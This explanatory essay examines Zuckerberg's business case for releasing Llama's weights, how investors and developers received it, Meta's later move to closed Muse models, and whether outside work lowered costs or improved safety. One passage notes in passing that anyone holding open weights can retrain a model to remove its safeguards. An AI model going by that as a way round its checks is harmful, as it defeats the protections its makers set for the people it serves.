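# Zuckerberg's February 2024 case for open source AI at Meta, and how it held up

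## What Zuckerberg told investors on 1 February 2024

Llama is a family of language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to write replies. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, released the first Llama models in February 2023. OpenAI and Google kept their strongest models on their own computers and sold access. Meta let outsiders download Llama and run it themselves, usually for free, although such models are expensive to train. On 1 February 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, explained to investors why he thought this was good business.

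Zuckerberg made his case on an earnings call, which a listed American company usually holds each quarter when it publishes its results. Executives read prepared remarks, then take questions from analysts at banks and brokerages. The audience is people who own the company's shares or estimate what they are worth, so Zuckerberg's case that day was about what openness did for Meta. He argued elsewhere that it was also good for the world.

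### Open weights and open source

Zuckerberg called Llama "open source", a software term that generally means anyone can read, copy and modify the code. Morrone (2024) explained the term two weeks after the call in *"Open" software needs an AI rethink*, adding that the rules and licences built around it do not fit AI easily. The difficulty comes from how engineers make a model. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, and a stranger who has the source code can read what each part does, correct it and rebuild the program. To make a language model, engineers write a training program and feed it text, and the training adjusts billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, until the model predicts the text well. The model's abilities and faults lie in those numbers, which no one can read the way they read code.

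An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, though its maker usually doesn't release the training data. Anyone with the weights can use the model on their own machines (running a trained model is called inference), train it further on their own data, compress it, or test it for faults. Without the original training data, they cannot rebuild it from scratch or check what it learned from. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the maker's products or a paid interface.

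Licences are a further difference. The Stack reported that the first LLaMA, as Meta then spelled it, came in sizes from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters under a licence for non-commercial research. Llama 2, released in July 2023, allowed commercial use, except by the largest companies. Whether such terms count as "open source" is disputed. LWN (2024), a news site for Linux developers, called the label "debatable at best" but acknowledged that Llama was more open than many alternatives. The distinction matters to Zuckerberg's argument because he based several of his claims about Llama on generalisations about software.

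### Earlier versions of the case

Zuckerberg had said most of this before February 2024. On Meta's April 2023 earnings call, according to Rev's *Meta Platforms $META Q1 2023 Earnings Call Transcript* (2023), he said that most companies training large language models had business models that pushed them towards a closed approach, and that he saw an opening for Meta to help create an open ecosystem. When Eric Sheridan of Goldman Sachs asked what he had in mind, Zuckerberg replied that Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud computing and so have a reason to keep their infrastructure to themselves. He said Meta has no such reason and would do better if the whole industry standardised on its tools. He cited as a precedent the Open Compute Project, through which Meta publishes hardware designs, and said that when other companies use the same designs, the cost can fall for Meta too.

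By July 2023, a week after the release of Llama 2, Zuckerberg's list of benefits was complete. Sheridan asked again, now about whether Llama might turn Meta into a supplier to businesses. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2023), Zuckerberg answered with safety, efficiency, standardisation and recruiting. He also explained the exception in the licence, saying that a company such as Microsoft or Amazon should pay Meta part of the revenue if it resold Llama as a service. He did not expect this to bring in much soon. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, added that investors should not expect a separate line of revenue from Llama at all. That December Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, was blunter about the cost than Zuckerberg ever was, saying there was "no commercial downside" to sharing. Slashdot, a technology news and discussion site, picked up his remarks.

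On 18 January 2024, two weeks before the February call, Zuckerberg announced in an Instagram video that Meta would try to build general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most of the mental work a person can. His caption promised to "open source it responsibly", VentureBeat reported. Many companies were trying to build general intelligence, but Nover noted in *Why Meta opened up* that only Zuckerberg said he wanted to give the result away. He qualified the promise in an interview with The Verge, quoted in Beebom's *Meta is Working to Achieve AGI* (2024), saying that he would "lean towards open source" for as long as that was safe and sensible, and that he did not want to be "locked into" it.

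### The argument on the call

In the transcript of Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Results Conference Call* (2024), openness is one part of what Zuckerberg calls a playbook for leading in AI, along with computing power, long-term research, data from Meta's own products, and rapid experimentation. He had just told investors that Meta would have computing power equal to about 600,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, and Li would shortly forecast capital spending of $30 billion to $37 billion for 2024. He acknowledged that some people had questions about how Meta benefited from giving away the results of so much computing.

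Zuckerberg's general rule was to share infrastructure and keep products private. He counted Llama as infrastructure, alongside PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building neural networks that Meta had developed and released. The case for sharing a model is that Meta gains more from outside improvements, becoming a standard and easier recruiting, taken together, than it loses when competitors have the same model. Zuckerberg did not quantify the gains or the loss. He described the benefits and then gave reasons to think the loss was small. This is a sensible way to argue when benefits are hard to measure, because even modest benefits are enough if the loss is close to zero, but the conclusion then depends heavily on the reasons for thinking the loss is small.

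Zuckerberg listed three benefits, the first of which combines two claims. One is that open source software is typically safer and more secure because a community examines it and sends back what it finds. For this to be true of Llama, outsiders must be able to find faults in model weights roughly as they do in code, they must report or fix those faults, and Meta must be able to include the fixes in its next model. In July 2023 Zuckerberg had said there was "a very good chance" that this would happen with AI. In February he made only the general claim about software and implied that it applied to models.

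The other half of the first benefit is cheaper operation. He gave no example in February, but in July he had cited quantization, which means storing each weight with fewer bits. A model with 65 billion weights takes up about 130 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 33 gigabytes at 4 bits, so the smaller version fits on far cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality. Meta, which hopes to run an assistant for billions of people, would save on every reply. It would gain even though competitors would save too, as Zuckerberg acknowledged. That gain depends on outsiders finding improvements that Meta's engineers would not have found as quickly, and on those improvements working in a large data centre as well as on a hobbyist's laptop.

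The second benefit, which Zuckerberg called "subtle", was becoming an industry standard. If other companies build on Llama, their inventions will already fit Meta's systems, and Meta can add them to its products faster than it could add inventions made for another model. This requires developers to choose Llama and keep choosing it as new models appear. Their inventions must also be public, or at least available to Meta. A firm that builds something valuable on Llama and keeps it secret makes Llama more popular but gives Meta nothing to integrate.

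The third benefit was recruiting. Zuckerberg said researchers like to work on open systems that many people will use, and in July he had added that newcomers would already know the tools. The claim is plausible, but openness was only one of Meta's attractions. Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent against Google*, wrote that Google was reportedly granting some researchers seven-figure sums in stock to keep them from leaving for OpenAI, and that a large supply of scarce chips also attracted researchers. Zuckerberg told The Verge that month that the best researchers want to work on the more ambitious problems. The recruiting claim counts in favour of openness only if some of the people Meta wanted came because of openness, and not for the money, the chips or the ambition.

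On the cost side Zuckerberg offered three premises.

- Other open models will be available anyway. If a competitor can download something about as good from another source, withholding Llama denies that competitor little.
- Turning a model into a product takes significant further work. Whoever downloads Llama still has to build the assistant, the interface and the customer base.
- Meta has unique data and product integrations, and it does not release those. He cited hundreds of billions of publicly shared images and tens of billions of public videos on Facebook and Instagram, and said that feedback from hundreds of millions of people using Meta's AI services would matter even more.

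Each of these was reasonable in early 2024. Llama 2 was popular with developers but, in Kahn's assessment, not quite as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4 or Google's Gemini, so Meta was not giving away the best model available. Meta's own AI products were young, and Li said on the same call that she did not expect them to drive meaningful revenue that year, so there was little income for a free model to undercut.

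The premises are in tension. Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be "the open source leader". The further Llama leads the other open models, the more likely it is to become the standard, but the more Meta gives competitors that they couldn't get elsewhere. The first premise also reduces the benefits of releasing Llama. If good open models would exist without Meta, so would much of the outside work on making models cheaper and safer, and Meta could use that work without releasing anything. In that case, openness adds only the outside work specific to Llama, the chance to set the standard, and help with recruiting.

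The second premise is the most likely to change, because turning a model into a product can take less work as models improve. The Decoder reported that Zuckerberg later acknowledged that the decision becomes more complicated when the model itself is the product, and said he did not think Meta was in that position. In February he also left out a condition he had stated the previous April, that Meta was not in the business of selling access to its infrastructure. A company that sells access to a model gives up revenue directly when it offers the weights for free. He mentioned safety only as a benefit and did not count the harm someone might do with downloaded weights as a drawback.

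Zuckerberg ended by saying that, for the reasons he had given, he expected openness to "continue to be the right approach" for Meta. He was already talking about research for Llama 5, 6 and 7, so the forecast reached well beyond Llama 3, the model then in training. It depended on his reasons and would hold for as long as they did. In July 2025 he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*), and Meta later kept its best models closed.

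### What the July 2024 letter added

Zuckerberg returned to the subject in July 2024 with an open letter, "Open Source AI is the Path Forward". Fortune (2024) judged that the Llama 3 models released that April and July had mostly caught up with closed competitors, and that the largest matched or beat them on several benchmarks. That made the question of cost more pressing than in February.

The letter's main addition to the business case was independence. Zuckerberg wrote that Meta must always have access to the best technology and must not depend on a competitor's closed platform, where the competitor can restrict what Meta builds. He connected this argument for Llama to Meta's experience with Apple, whose rules govern what Meta's apps may do on an iPhone. He had already complained on the July 2023 call that Apple did not allow some features Meta would have liked to build. On the February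 2024 call, he described Apple's new terms for rival app stores in Europe as "so onerous" that he doubted any developer would accept them.

This is a strong reason for Meta to have its own model, but it doesn't explain why Meta should give the model away, since a closed model built in-house would free Meta from its competitors just as well. Zuckerberg argued that if Meta were the only user of Llama, outsiders would not build the tools, chip optimisations and integrations that keep a platform competitive, and Meta would in time fall behind the platforms it was trying to avoid. The argument from independence is therefore only as strong as the argument from standards.

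He also stated that selling access to AI models was not Meta's business, a condition missing from the February version of his argument. He added a new reason to think Meta would lose little by giving its models away. AI development was so competitive, he wrote, that giving away any one model did not give away much of an advantage over the next best one. M.G. Siegler, a technology writer, thought this was a good point at the time but expected the race to slow eventually. A lead would then last longer, and Meta would lose more by giving it away.

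Doubters mentioned in The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) had a less flattering explanation of the policy. They thought Meta had come late to AI and wanted to open up competition in the field by making a powerful model free. This is compatible with nearly everything Zuckerberg said. A company that is behind has less to lose by opening its models, and free models most hurt the companies that charge for theirs. But if lateness was the real reason, the policy would probably change once Meta caught up or began to sell its own models.

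### How investors, the press and developers received it

Meta's shares rose 20.3% the next day, adding $196 billion to the company's value, the largest one-day gain by any company in Wall Street's history. *Meta surges with record $196 billion gain in stock market value* (Samrhitha A, Venugopal and Mikolajczak, 2024) attributes the rise to the results and the dividend. Meta (2024) had reported quarterly revenue of $40.1 billion, up 25% on a year earlier, and net income of $14.0 billion, about three times the figure a year earlier. It had also announced its first dividend and a $50 billion increase in its share buyback programme. The rise in the share price therefore doesn't show what investors thought of the case for openness. In a note quoted by BNN Bloomberg (2024), Brian Nowak of Morgan Stanley praised Meta's execution, growth, use of capital and coming AI tools.

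None of the seven analysts who asked questions on the call raised open source. They asked about advertising, messaging revenue, capital spending, the dividend, Apple's App Store and the new assistant. Even Sheridan, who had asked about openness in April and July 2023, asked about efficiency and spending this time. Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan came closest when he asked why Meta had moved its long-term research laboratory, FAIR, closer to the team that built Llama. Zuckerberg talked about planning for later versions of the model but said nothing about releasing them. His prepared remarks may have satisfied the analysts, or they may have cared more about other things.

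Press coverage divided along similar lines. *Mark Zuckerberg explained how Meta will crush Google and Microsoft at AI* (Sternlicht, 2024), published on the evening of the call, led with Meta's store of data and the size of its spending, and mentioned Llama's openness near the end as a further advantage. *Meta stock surges 20% as Mark Zuckerberg’s ‘year of efficiency’ becomes permanent* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024) did not mention openness. Writers who followed the AI industry gave it more space. VentureBeat called Meta's account of its AI strategy the deepest from any big technology company reporting that week, and noted that people were already sharing the passage on openness widely on social media. An analyst's note, *Meta's Zuckerberg lays out AI vision with heavy dose of open source* (Constellation Research, 2024), said the passage was easy to overlook beside the financial results but suggested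 that Zuckerberg's AI ambitions might matter more in the long run.

Developers debated Zuckerberg's reasons in the few dozen comments under Slashdot's *Mark Zuckerberg Explains Why Meta Open-Sources Its AI* (2024). They are a small and self-selected group, but their objections were more substantive than anything the analysts asked. One reader found the reasons succinct, compelling and useful for persuading a sceptical boss, but still did not trust Zuckerberg. Another objected that the licence was not really open, because it barred developers from using Llama's output to train models outside the Llama family and required a separate licence from Meta for any model that became extremely widely used. A third recognised the business strategy of "commoditizing your supply chain", in which a company makes the things it depends on cheap and interchangeable so that no supplier can take its profits.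 Another commenter told investors not to worry because Meta had kept back the trained weights, but Meta had in fact released them.

In November 2024, nine months after the call and four months after the letter, Fortune reported that investors were still puzzled by the policy Zuckerberg had tried to explain. A Berkeley professor told the magazine that what Meta gained from openness was "the big puzzle".

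## The case for keeping models closed, and Meta's change of policy

Investors had some reason to be puzzled, because a company that spends billions of dollars on a technology normally charges for it, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did for their best models. By October 2026 Meta was charging for its best model too, and releasing the weights of an older one.

### What a company gives up when it releases weights

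The maker of a model pays for training once and for inference on every request. A company with a closed model recovers the training cost by charging more for each request than it costs to answer. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 to run per million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and the maker charges $5. It breaks even after selling 250 trillion tokens. If it publishes the weights, any firm with suitable chips can sell access to the same model without having paid to train it. Competition might push the price down to $1.20, and the maker would then have to sell twenty times as much to break even. These figures are invented, but they show why companies that sell access keep their weights private. According to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026), Llama gave Meta influence over the wider industry, while rivals earned more revenue by selling access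 to their models.

Companies that build their own models also gain from open ones. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published two versions of its R1 reasoning model that it had made by further training Llama models. Meta had paid to develop those Llama models, and DeepSeek was competing with it for developers.

Releasing a model's weights is also permanent, because a company can't recall weights that thousands of people have copied. If someone discovers a dangerous ability in a closed model, the maker can retrain it, filter its replies or switch it off. The maker of an open-weight model can only publish a better version and hope that people move to it. A company that is unsure how dangerous a model is, or how much it could earn, therefore has a reason to wait, since it can still publish the weights later. In February 2024 Zuckerberg weighed releasing Llama against withholding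 it, but he did not consider releasing it after Meta had sold access for a while and learned more about the model's faults.

Some sceptics agreed that openness was good for Meta, but for a less high-minded reason than better software. Two products are complements if people use them together, so a fall in the price of one increases demand for the other, as cheap petrol does for cars. The programmer Joel Spolsky argued in a 2002 essay that technology companies try to "commoditise" their complements, making them cheap and interchangeable while keeping their own product scarce. Meta's scarce product is the attention of billions of people, which it sells to advertisers. Language models are a complement because they can write advertisements, generate posts and answer a shop's customers on WhatsApp. Cheap models make all of that cheaper and also reduce what OpenAI can charge. A latecomer with little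 prospect of selling its own model might well try to lower its competitors' prices.

Zuckerberg did not have to deny any of this. He answered the commercial case as he had answered investors, by saying that releasing Llama cost Meta little, whatever it did to other companies. In July 2024 he added the condition that Meta did not sell access to models. That is a good answer to the arithmetic above, but only for a company that has no such sales and therefore no margin to lose on them.

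### From Llama 4 to a closed Muse Spark

Zuckerberg had never promised to release everything. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2024, he said Meta would not release a model if there were a qualitative change in what it could do and Meta thought releasing it would be irresponsible. When Patel asked about a model that had cost $10 billion to develop, Zuckerberg said he would release it as long as doing so helped Meta.

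The first serious trouble came in April 2025, when Meta released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, with open weights, and their quality disappointed many developers. Meta had advertised a high rank for Maverick on LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, but had earned it with an unreleased experimental version tuned for conversation. LMArena said Meta should have made that clearer. Meta also postponed the release of Behemoth, a much larger Llama 4 model that it had previewed the day it released Scout and Maverick.

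That summer Zuckerberg formed Meta Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang, who had run the data company Scale AI. In July 2025 the New York Times reported that senior people in the new division had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model. On 30 July Zuckerberg published a short letter, "Personal Superintelligence", about AI that surpasses people and that each person could direct towards their own goals. He wrote that Meta should share the benefits as widely as possible, but warned that it would need to be careful with open releases because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns.

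On the earnings call that day, Zuckerberg said his thinking had not particularly changed. He said Meta had always released some models and kept others closed, and that he expected it to keep sharing leading ones. He gave two reasons for holding some back. Some models were becoming too large for most outsiders to use, so releasing them might mainly help competitors, and models close to superintelligence would raise different safety concerns. The remark about competitors was a change from eighteen months earlier, when he had told investors that competitors' use of Llama took little away from Meta.

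Zuckerberg's public language changed more slowly than Meta's plans. In October 2025 he still spoke of "our approach of advancing open source AI", according to Meta's transcript (2025). In December, Bloomberg and CNBC reported that Meta was developing a successor to Llama, code-named Avocado, which it might keep closed and sell. Bloomberg added that Meta was training Avocado partly on the outputs of open-weight models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba. If so, Meta was benefiting from other companies' openness while preparing to withdraw its own, as one would expect if good open models exist whether or not Meta releases any.

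Meta released the new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 but did not release its weights. One press account gives July 2026 as the launch date, but *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) dates the first, closed version to April. Zuckerberg's remarks in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) fit the earlier date. He said on 29 July that Meta had shipped Muse Spark 1.1 within the past month. Meta also offered that version to outside developers through a new public API, which lets their programs send requests to a model on Meta's computers.

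### The partial return

In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, a long essay published on 10 August 2026, Zuckerberg argued for spreading superintelligence widely. Late in the essay, he wrote that because the new division was now running, Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". He thus acknowledged that Meta had stopped releasing them, and he promised to release only some. He also gave Meta's independent directors the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each model met them.

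Meta released the first model, Muse Glimmer, that day. It has 30 billion parameters, and Meta made it by distillation, training it on the outputs of the larger, closed Muse Spark. Meta published it under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence, according to Kitson (2026) in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta also promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then the most advanced model it offered.

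Muse Spark 1.3 followed on 2 September. Constantin reported that Wang called it competitive with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and ahead of any Chinese model, and that Meta had not decided whether to release its weights. On 12 October Meta launched Muse Wonder, which Zuckerberg called its first frontier model, along with a stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that, as of that day, Meta had not said whether it would publish the weights. Three days later Meta released the weights of a different model, Muse Spark Open, and Wang said Meta did not generally release its most advanced technology.

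Muse Spark Open is almost certainly the promised version 1.2. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) thought it was 1.2 with extra safety training, which would have lowered its score by one point on a widely used index of model ability. He rejected a theory that it was version 1.3 damaged by safety training. The file name of the picture on Meta's announcement also refers to version 1.2.

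| Date | Model | What Meta did with the weights |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Released them |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark | Kept them |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Kept them and sold access |
| By 10 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Kept them at first and promised to release them |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Released them |
| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Kept them, with no decision on a later release |
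| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Kept them and sold access |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Released them, probably those of version 1.2 with extra safety training |

When Meta reported its third-quarter results on 21 October, Zuckerberg told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Muse, the personal agent Meta launched in August (Veiga, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*, 2026). Neither Veiga's report nor Gerut's *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (2026) mentions open models. Both focus on revenue, legal costs and the new AI products, and Gerut's also focuses on spending.

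### Meta's reasons, stated and inferred

Safety was the reason Meta's executives gave most often for keeping models closed. It came up in the April 2024 podcast, the July 2025 letter and Wang's remarks of October 2026. It is a plausible reason for withholding Muse Wonder, Meta's most capable model, but it explains less well why Muse Spark was closed in April 2026. In October Meta released what was probably a later version of Spark, after extra safety training, and said it met the company's thresholds. Meta could presumably have prepared the earlier version the same way, unless the training or the thresholds weren't ready.

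Size is a weaker reason to keep a model closed. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, more than almost anyone can run at home, yet Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes it running on two Apple desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them. (At 8 bits per weight, the model takes up about 816 gigabytes.) People without such machines can rent the model from a hosting company. Zuckerberg's related worry, that competitors would be the main beneficiaries, still stands.

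According to Kitson's summary of a Bloomberg report, Wang also cited "performance", which might mean the size of the models or the advantage of having a better one than everyone else. The August essay implies a more ordinary explanation for the pause, that the division was rebuilding Meta's models from scratch and had other things to do first.

It is a well-supported inference that Meta kept Muse closed for revenue, though nobody at the company gave that reason. Zuckerberg told investors in July 2026 that he saw a large opportunity in selling to businesses, including through the API, and Meta needed the money more than it had in 2024. It spent $34.9 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026 alone, Gerut reported, about as much as it had expected to spend in the whole of 2024. Its free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, was minus $2.1 billion, against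 $10.6 billion a year earlier. On the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), in *Muse Wonder*, Zuckerberg recalled deciding to commit $100 billion or more before he had seen the new models.

Outsiders also offered explanations for the return to openness. Nolan suggested that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, reassure investors and gain a political argument for government support. Zuckerberg did ask for political help in the essay, calling for looser rules on training data and distillation so that American open models could compete with Chinese ones. Kitson noted that the releases fit the European Union's AI Act, which exempts open-source models from some documentation duties. The exemption is unlikely to have been a large part of the motive, because it does not cover the most capable models, which regulators class as posing systemic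 risk. The commercial restrictions in Muse Spark Open's licence also make it doubtful that the model would count as open source.

The sequence of events does not fit the theory that Meta was open only because it was behind. Meta was still behind, by Nolan's account, when it closed Muse Spark in April 2026. After Llama 4, it arguably had less to lose from openness than before. The change was that Meta was preparing to charge. The theory fits Muse Wonder better, since that model is close to the frontier as well as for sale.

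Zuckerberg wrote in his essay that the most dangerous scenario would be leading labs "training powerful models and keeping them for themselves". Meta's own policy for Muse Wonder resembles this but does not quite match it, because Meta keeps the weights but sells access to the model. On that reading, his criticism doesn't apply to OpenAI or Anthropic for selling closed models either.

### Whether openness still cost Meta little

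Zuckerberg's prediction that other open models would be available anyway has held up very well. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 and Zhipu AI released GLM-5.3 in August, and Lambert rated both above Muse Spark Open. He counted more than 20 Chinese open-weight models better than the best Western one, excluding Muse Spark Open and Beam, a new model from the American company Reflection. Competitors could already download a better free model than Meta's, so Meta gave away very little in October, except to customers who avoid Chinese models.

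The same test favors keeping Muse Wonder closed. On traditional benchmarks, Lambert placed it behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all of them closed. Anyone who downloaded Muse Wonder would get something they could not get free elsewhere. Applied strictly, Zuckerberg's reasoning of February 2024 supports releasing a model only when free alternatives are about as good, and Meta acted accordingly in October 2026.

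The claim that a model needs much further work before it is a product still holds for Meta's Muse agent, which needs an app, a customer base and connections to other services, but not for its API, where the model is nearly the whole product. On the day Meta released Muse Spark Open, seven outside platforms were already offering access to it, presumably because Meta had given them the weights in advance. Zuckerberg had conceded in 2024 that deciding whether to open source a model would be harder if the model became the product, and the published contents of the October 2026 Cheeky Pint episode include a segment called "Why the model is the product".

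Meta's private data and its connections to its own apps still protect it from competitors. An average of 3.64 billion people used at least one of those apps each day in the third quarter of 2026, and releasing weights gives a competitor none of those users. The new models may increase this advantage. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) advertises memory as a main feature, which carries what the model has learned about a person from one conversation to the next. A competitor with Muse Wonder's weights would get this ability but not the information saved from users' earlier conversations.

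The premise that failed is the one Zuckerberg added in July 2024, that selling access to models was not Meta's business. On Meta's July 2026 call, he said he expected to build a large business serving large customers, and that Meta was receiving many offers for its computing power at well above what it had paid. Meta is now acquiring the same reason to keep its models secret that he had attributed to the cloud companies in April 2023. So far, though, this business is mostly planned. Advertising brought in $59.4 billion of Meta's $60.8 billion of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Susan Li attributed the growth in the apps' other revenue mainly to WhatsApp messaging and subscriptions. Even if an open release had wiped out the API's sales that quarter, Meta's total revenue would barely have changed.

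A short lead is worth little to a company that doesn't sell its model, but the prospect of those sales makes it very valuable. In July 2024 Zuckerberg treated close competition as a reason to give models away. In the August 2026 essay he again assumed close competition, but concluded that "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable", because people always want the most advanced model, or the best at a given price. He was writing about the United States and China, but the reasoning applies equally to companies.

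Keeping weights closed does not protect a lead completely, because competitors can pay for a model's replies and train on them, a practice called distillation. Zuckerberg defended it in the essay, arguing that "you can learn from anything you can observe". But distillation takes longer than downloading the weights, which takes hours, and it usually loses some of the model's ability. Meta promised the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 on 10 August, when it was the company's best model, and released them 66 days later, when it had two better models to sell. No one at Meta has said that the delay was deliberate, but it let Meta charge for its best model first and give it away once it was older. Giving away an older model costs Meta little as long as customers will pay for the improvements in newer ones.

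## Did outside developers make Meta's models cheaper and safer?

The first benefit Zuckerberg claimed was that outside developers would make Llama safer and cheaper to run, and that Meta would share in both improvements. The claim about cost is easier to check, because an engineer can measure how many replies a chip produces before and after a change, but nobody can count the attacks that a safer model prevented.

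### How outside work could lower Meta's bill

To generate each token of a reply, chips read the model's weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. They also store intermediate results for each conversation, and early programs reserved much more memory for these than most conversations needed. In 2023 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley released vLLM, a free program that allots this memory in small blocks as a conversation grows, so the same chip can handle more conversations. Quantization, Zuckerberg's example in July 2023, stores the weights in fewer bits, which saves both memory and the time spent reading it. Chip makers can also tune their hardware and its software to a model that many customers run.

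On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2024, Zuckerberg said that running models 10% more efficiently would save Meta billions or tens of billions of dollars over time. Competitors using the same methods would also save money. If outsiders found ways to cut inference costs by 10%, a hypothetical Meta bill of $10 billion a year would fall by $1 billion, and a competitor's $5 billion bill would fall by $500 million.

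The competitor's saving hurts Meta less than it might seem to, because companies that sell access to similar models tend to pass savings on, since customers can easily switch. Meta gave its assistant away and earned its money from advertising, so it could keep the savings or spend them on better replies. That advantage shrinks as Meta sells more access itself. The $1 billion is the most that releasing Llama could be worth in this example. If outsiders would have found four fifths of the savings anyway by working on other open models, the release was worth $200 million a year.

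Zuckerberg gave a fuller explanation on the January 2025 earnings call, whose transcript appears in Steiner's *Zuckerberg says he’s focused on growing Facebook’s ‘cultural influence’* (2025). He again cited the Open Compute Project, through which Meta had shared its hardware designs, and said secrecy would have brought little advantage because others had designed similar hardware first. He expected chip makers and developer platforms to optimise for Llama, as suppliers had for those designs, and to produce improvements that Meta could "in some cases, use too". Eric Sheridan had asked how openness might affect the cost of AI, but Zuckerberg didn't name an improvement that Meta had adopted or put a figure on the savings.

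Susan Li was more specific about hardware costs on that call, and neither of her examples depended on outside work on Llama. Meta would keep its servers for about five and a half years, and it was designing its own chips for work that standard chips did not suit. Custom chips are, if anything, a move away from the common hardware that Zuckerberg hoped the industry would tune for Llama. Li also said that most of Meta's capital spending in 2025 would go to its core business of feeds and advertising, so savings on Llama would apply to the smaller share of that spending.

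### What Meta took from outside

vLLM, inference software developed outside Meta, is the best evidence that outside work reached Meta's own computers. In 2025 Meta's engineers reported that vLLM had outperformed the company's internal inference software in a set-up that uses one group of machines to process prompts and another to generate replies. They were also contributing improvements to vLLM. Zuckerberg had predicted this exchange, although a comparison of speed doesn't show how much money Meta saved.

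It is less clear that Meta had to release Llama to get vLLM. The Berkeley researchers needed large models to test their program on, and their 2023 paper used LLaMA and OPT, an earlier Meta release. Another widely used program, llama.cpp, began that year as one programmer's attempt to run LLaMA on a laptop. Meta's early releases therefore probably sped up this work. But once such a program exists, a company can use it just as well with secret weights, and by 2026 developers had many Chinese models to test on. The argument for releasing models was stronger for the first Llama models than for Meta's current ones.

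In October 2026, improvements were mostly flowing from Meta to outside developers. Meta released Muse Spark Open together with new kernels, the small programs that carry out single operations on a chip. According to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), a post by Meta's own PyTorch team, these kernels ran 1.03 to 3.95 times as fast as hand-written ones on an Nvidia chip. On an AMD chip, the gains for single operations were similar, but the whole system handled only 3% more work. This difference is normal. If an operation takes up 4% of the total time, making it 3.95 times as fast cuts the total by about 3%. Meta's engineers did this work, but users can retune the kernels for other chips, so some improvements may come back to Meta.

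The PyTorch post also confirms that Muse Spark Open is version 1.2, and adds that it has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, whose weights Meta had not released. An outsider who finds a faster way to run the open model has therefore probably found one for the closed model too. Meta can use these improvements without giving away its newest model, which is a better argument for its present policy than anything Zuckerberg said in 2024. But attackers can also study the open model for weaknesses that the closed one may share.

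Meta has also learned from models that other companies released. When Doug Anmuth asked about DeepSeek in January 2025, Zuckerberg said it had made advances that Meta hoped to implement in its own systems. If Bloomberg's later report about Avocado was right, Meta also trained a model partly on the outputs of other companies' open models. DeepSeek had itself used Llama, but it might well have published its methods even without Llama.

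Outside tools have probably saved Meta a substantial amount of money, but nobody has shown that it had to keep releasing models to get them. Meta could settle the question by publishing its cost per million tokens over several years, along with which reductions came from outside developers and which of those came from work on Llama, but it has little reason to give competitors those figures.

### Why reviewing weights differs from reviewing code

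Part of the case for having many reviewers is that together they are more likely to find a given flaw. If each reviewer independently has a 1% chance of finding it, ten have about a 10% chance between them, and a hundred have about 63%. The true figures are lower because real reviewers often look in the same places, but more people still find more flaws. With ordinary software, someone can usually trace a flaw to particular lines of code, and the maintainers can publish a corrected version.

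Outside scrutiny can make the code around a model safer. In 2024 the security company Oligo found a flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications on Llama, that could have let an attacker run commands on a server. Oligo told Meta, which fixed the flaw within weeks.

A fault in the model itself is harder to repair. A tester can show that certain prompts produce dangerous answers, but can't usually identify the weights responsible. Meta then has to train the model further and check that this hasn't caused new faults. A company that has customised the old model has to repeat that work on the new one to get the fix. Anyone with the weights can also use further training to remove the safeguards.

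*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave the scrutiny argument qualified support less than four weeks after Zuckerberg's call. One of the paper's 25 authors, Joelle Pineau, worked at Meta. Kapoor and colleagues argued that some safety research needs access to weights, and that the filters on closed models make certain studies impossible. Companies also retire closed models, after which nobody can repeat an experiment on them. But releasing weights doesn't guarantee that anyone will scrutinize the model, and answering some questions, such as where a model's biases come from, also requires the training data.

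They also noted that the maker of an open model usually can't see how people use it. This is a problem for Zuckerberg's version of the argument. A company that runs a closed model can find attempted misuse in its own records and train the model to resist it. Meta has to rely on whoever finds a weakness in a downloaded copy to report it rather than exploit it.

### How much risk open weights add

Kapoor and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, the harm they make possible beyond what people could already do with closed models or older technology such as web search. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the six steps of their test:

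1. Specify the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Examine the existing defences.
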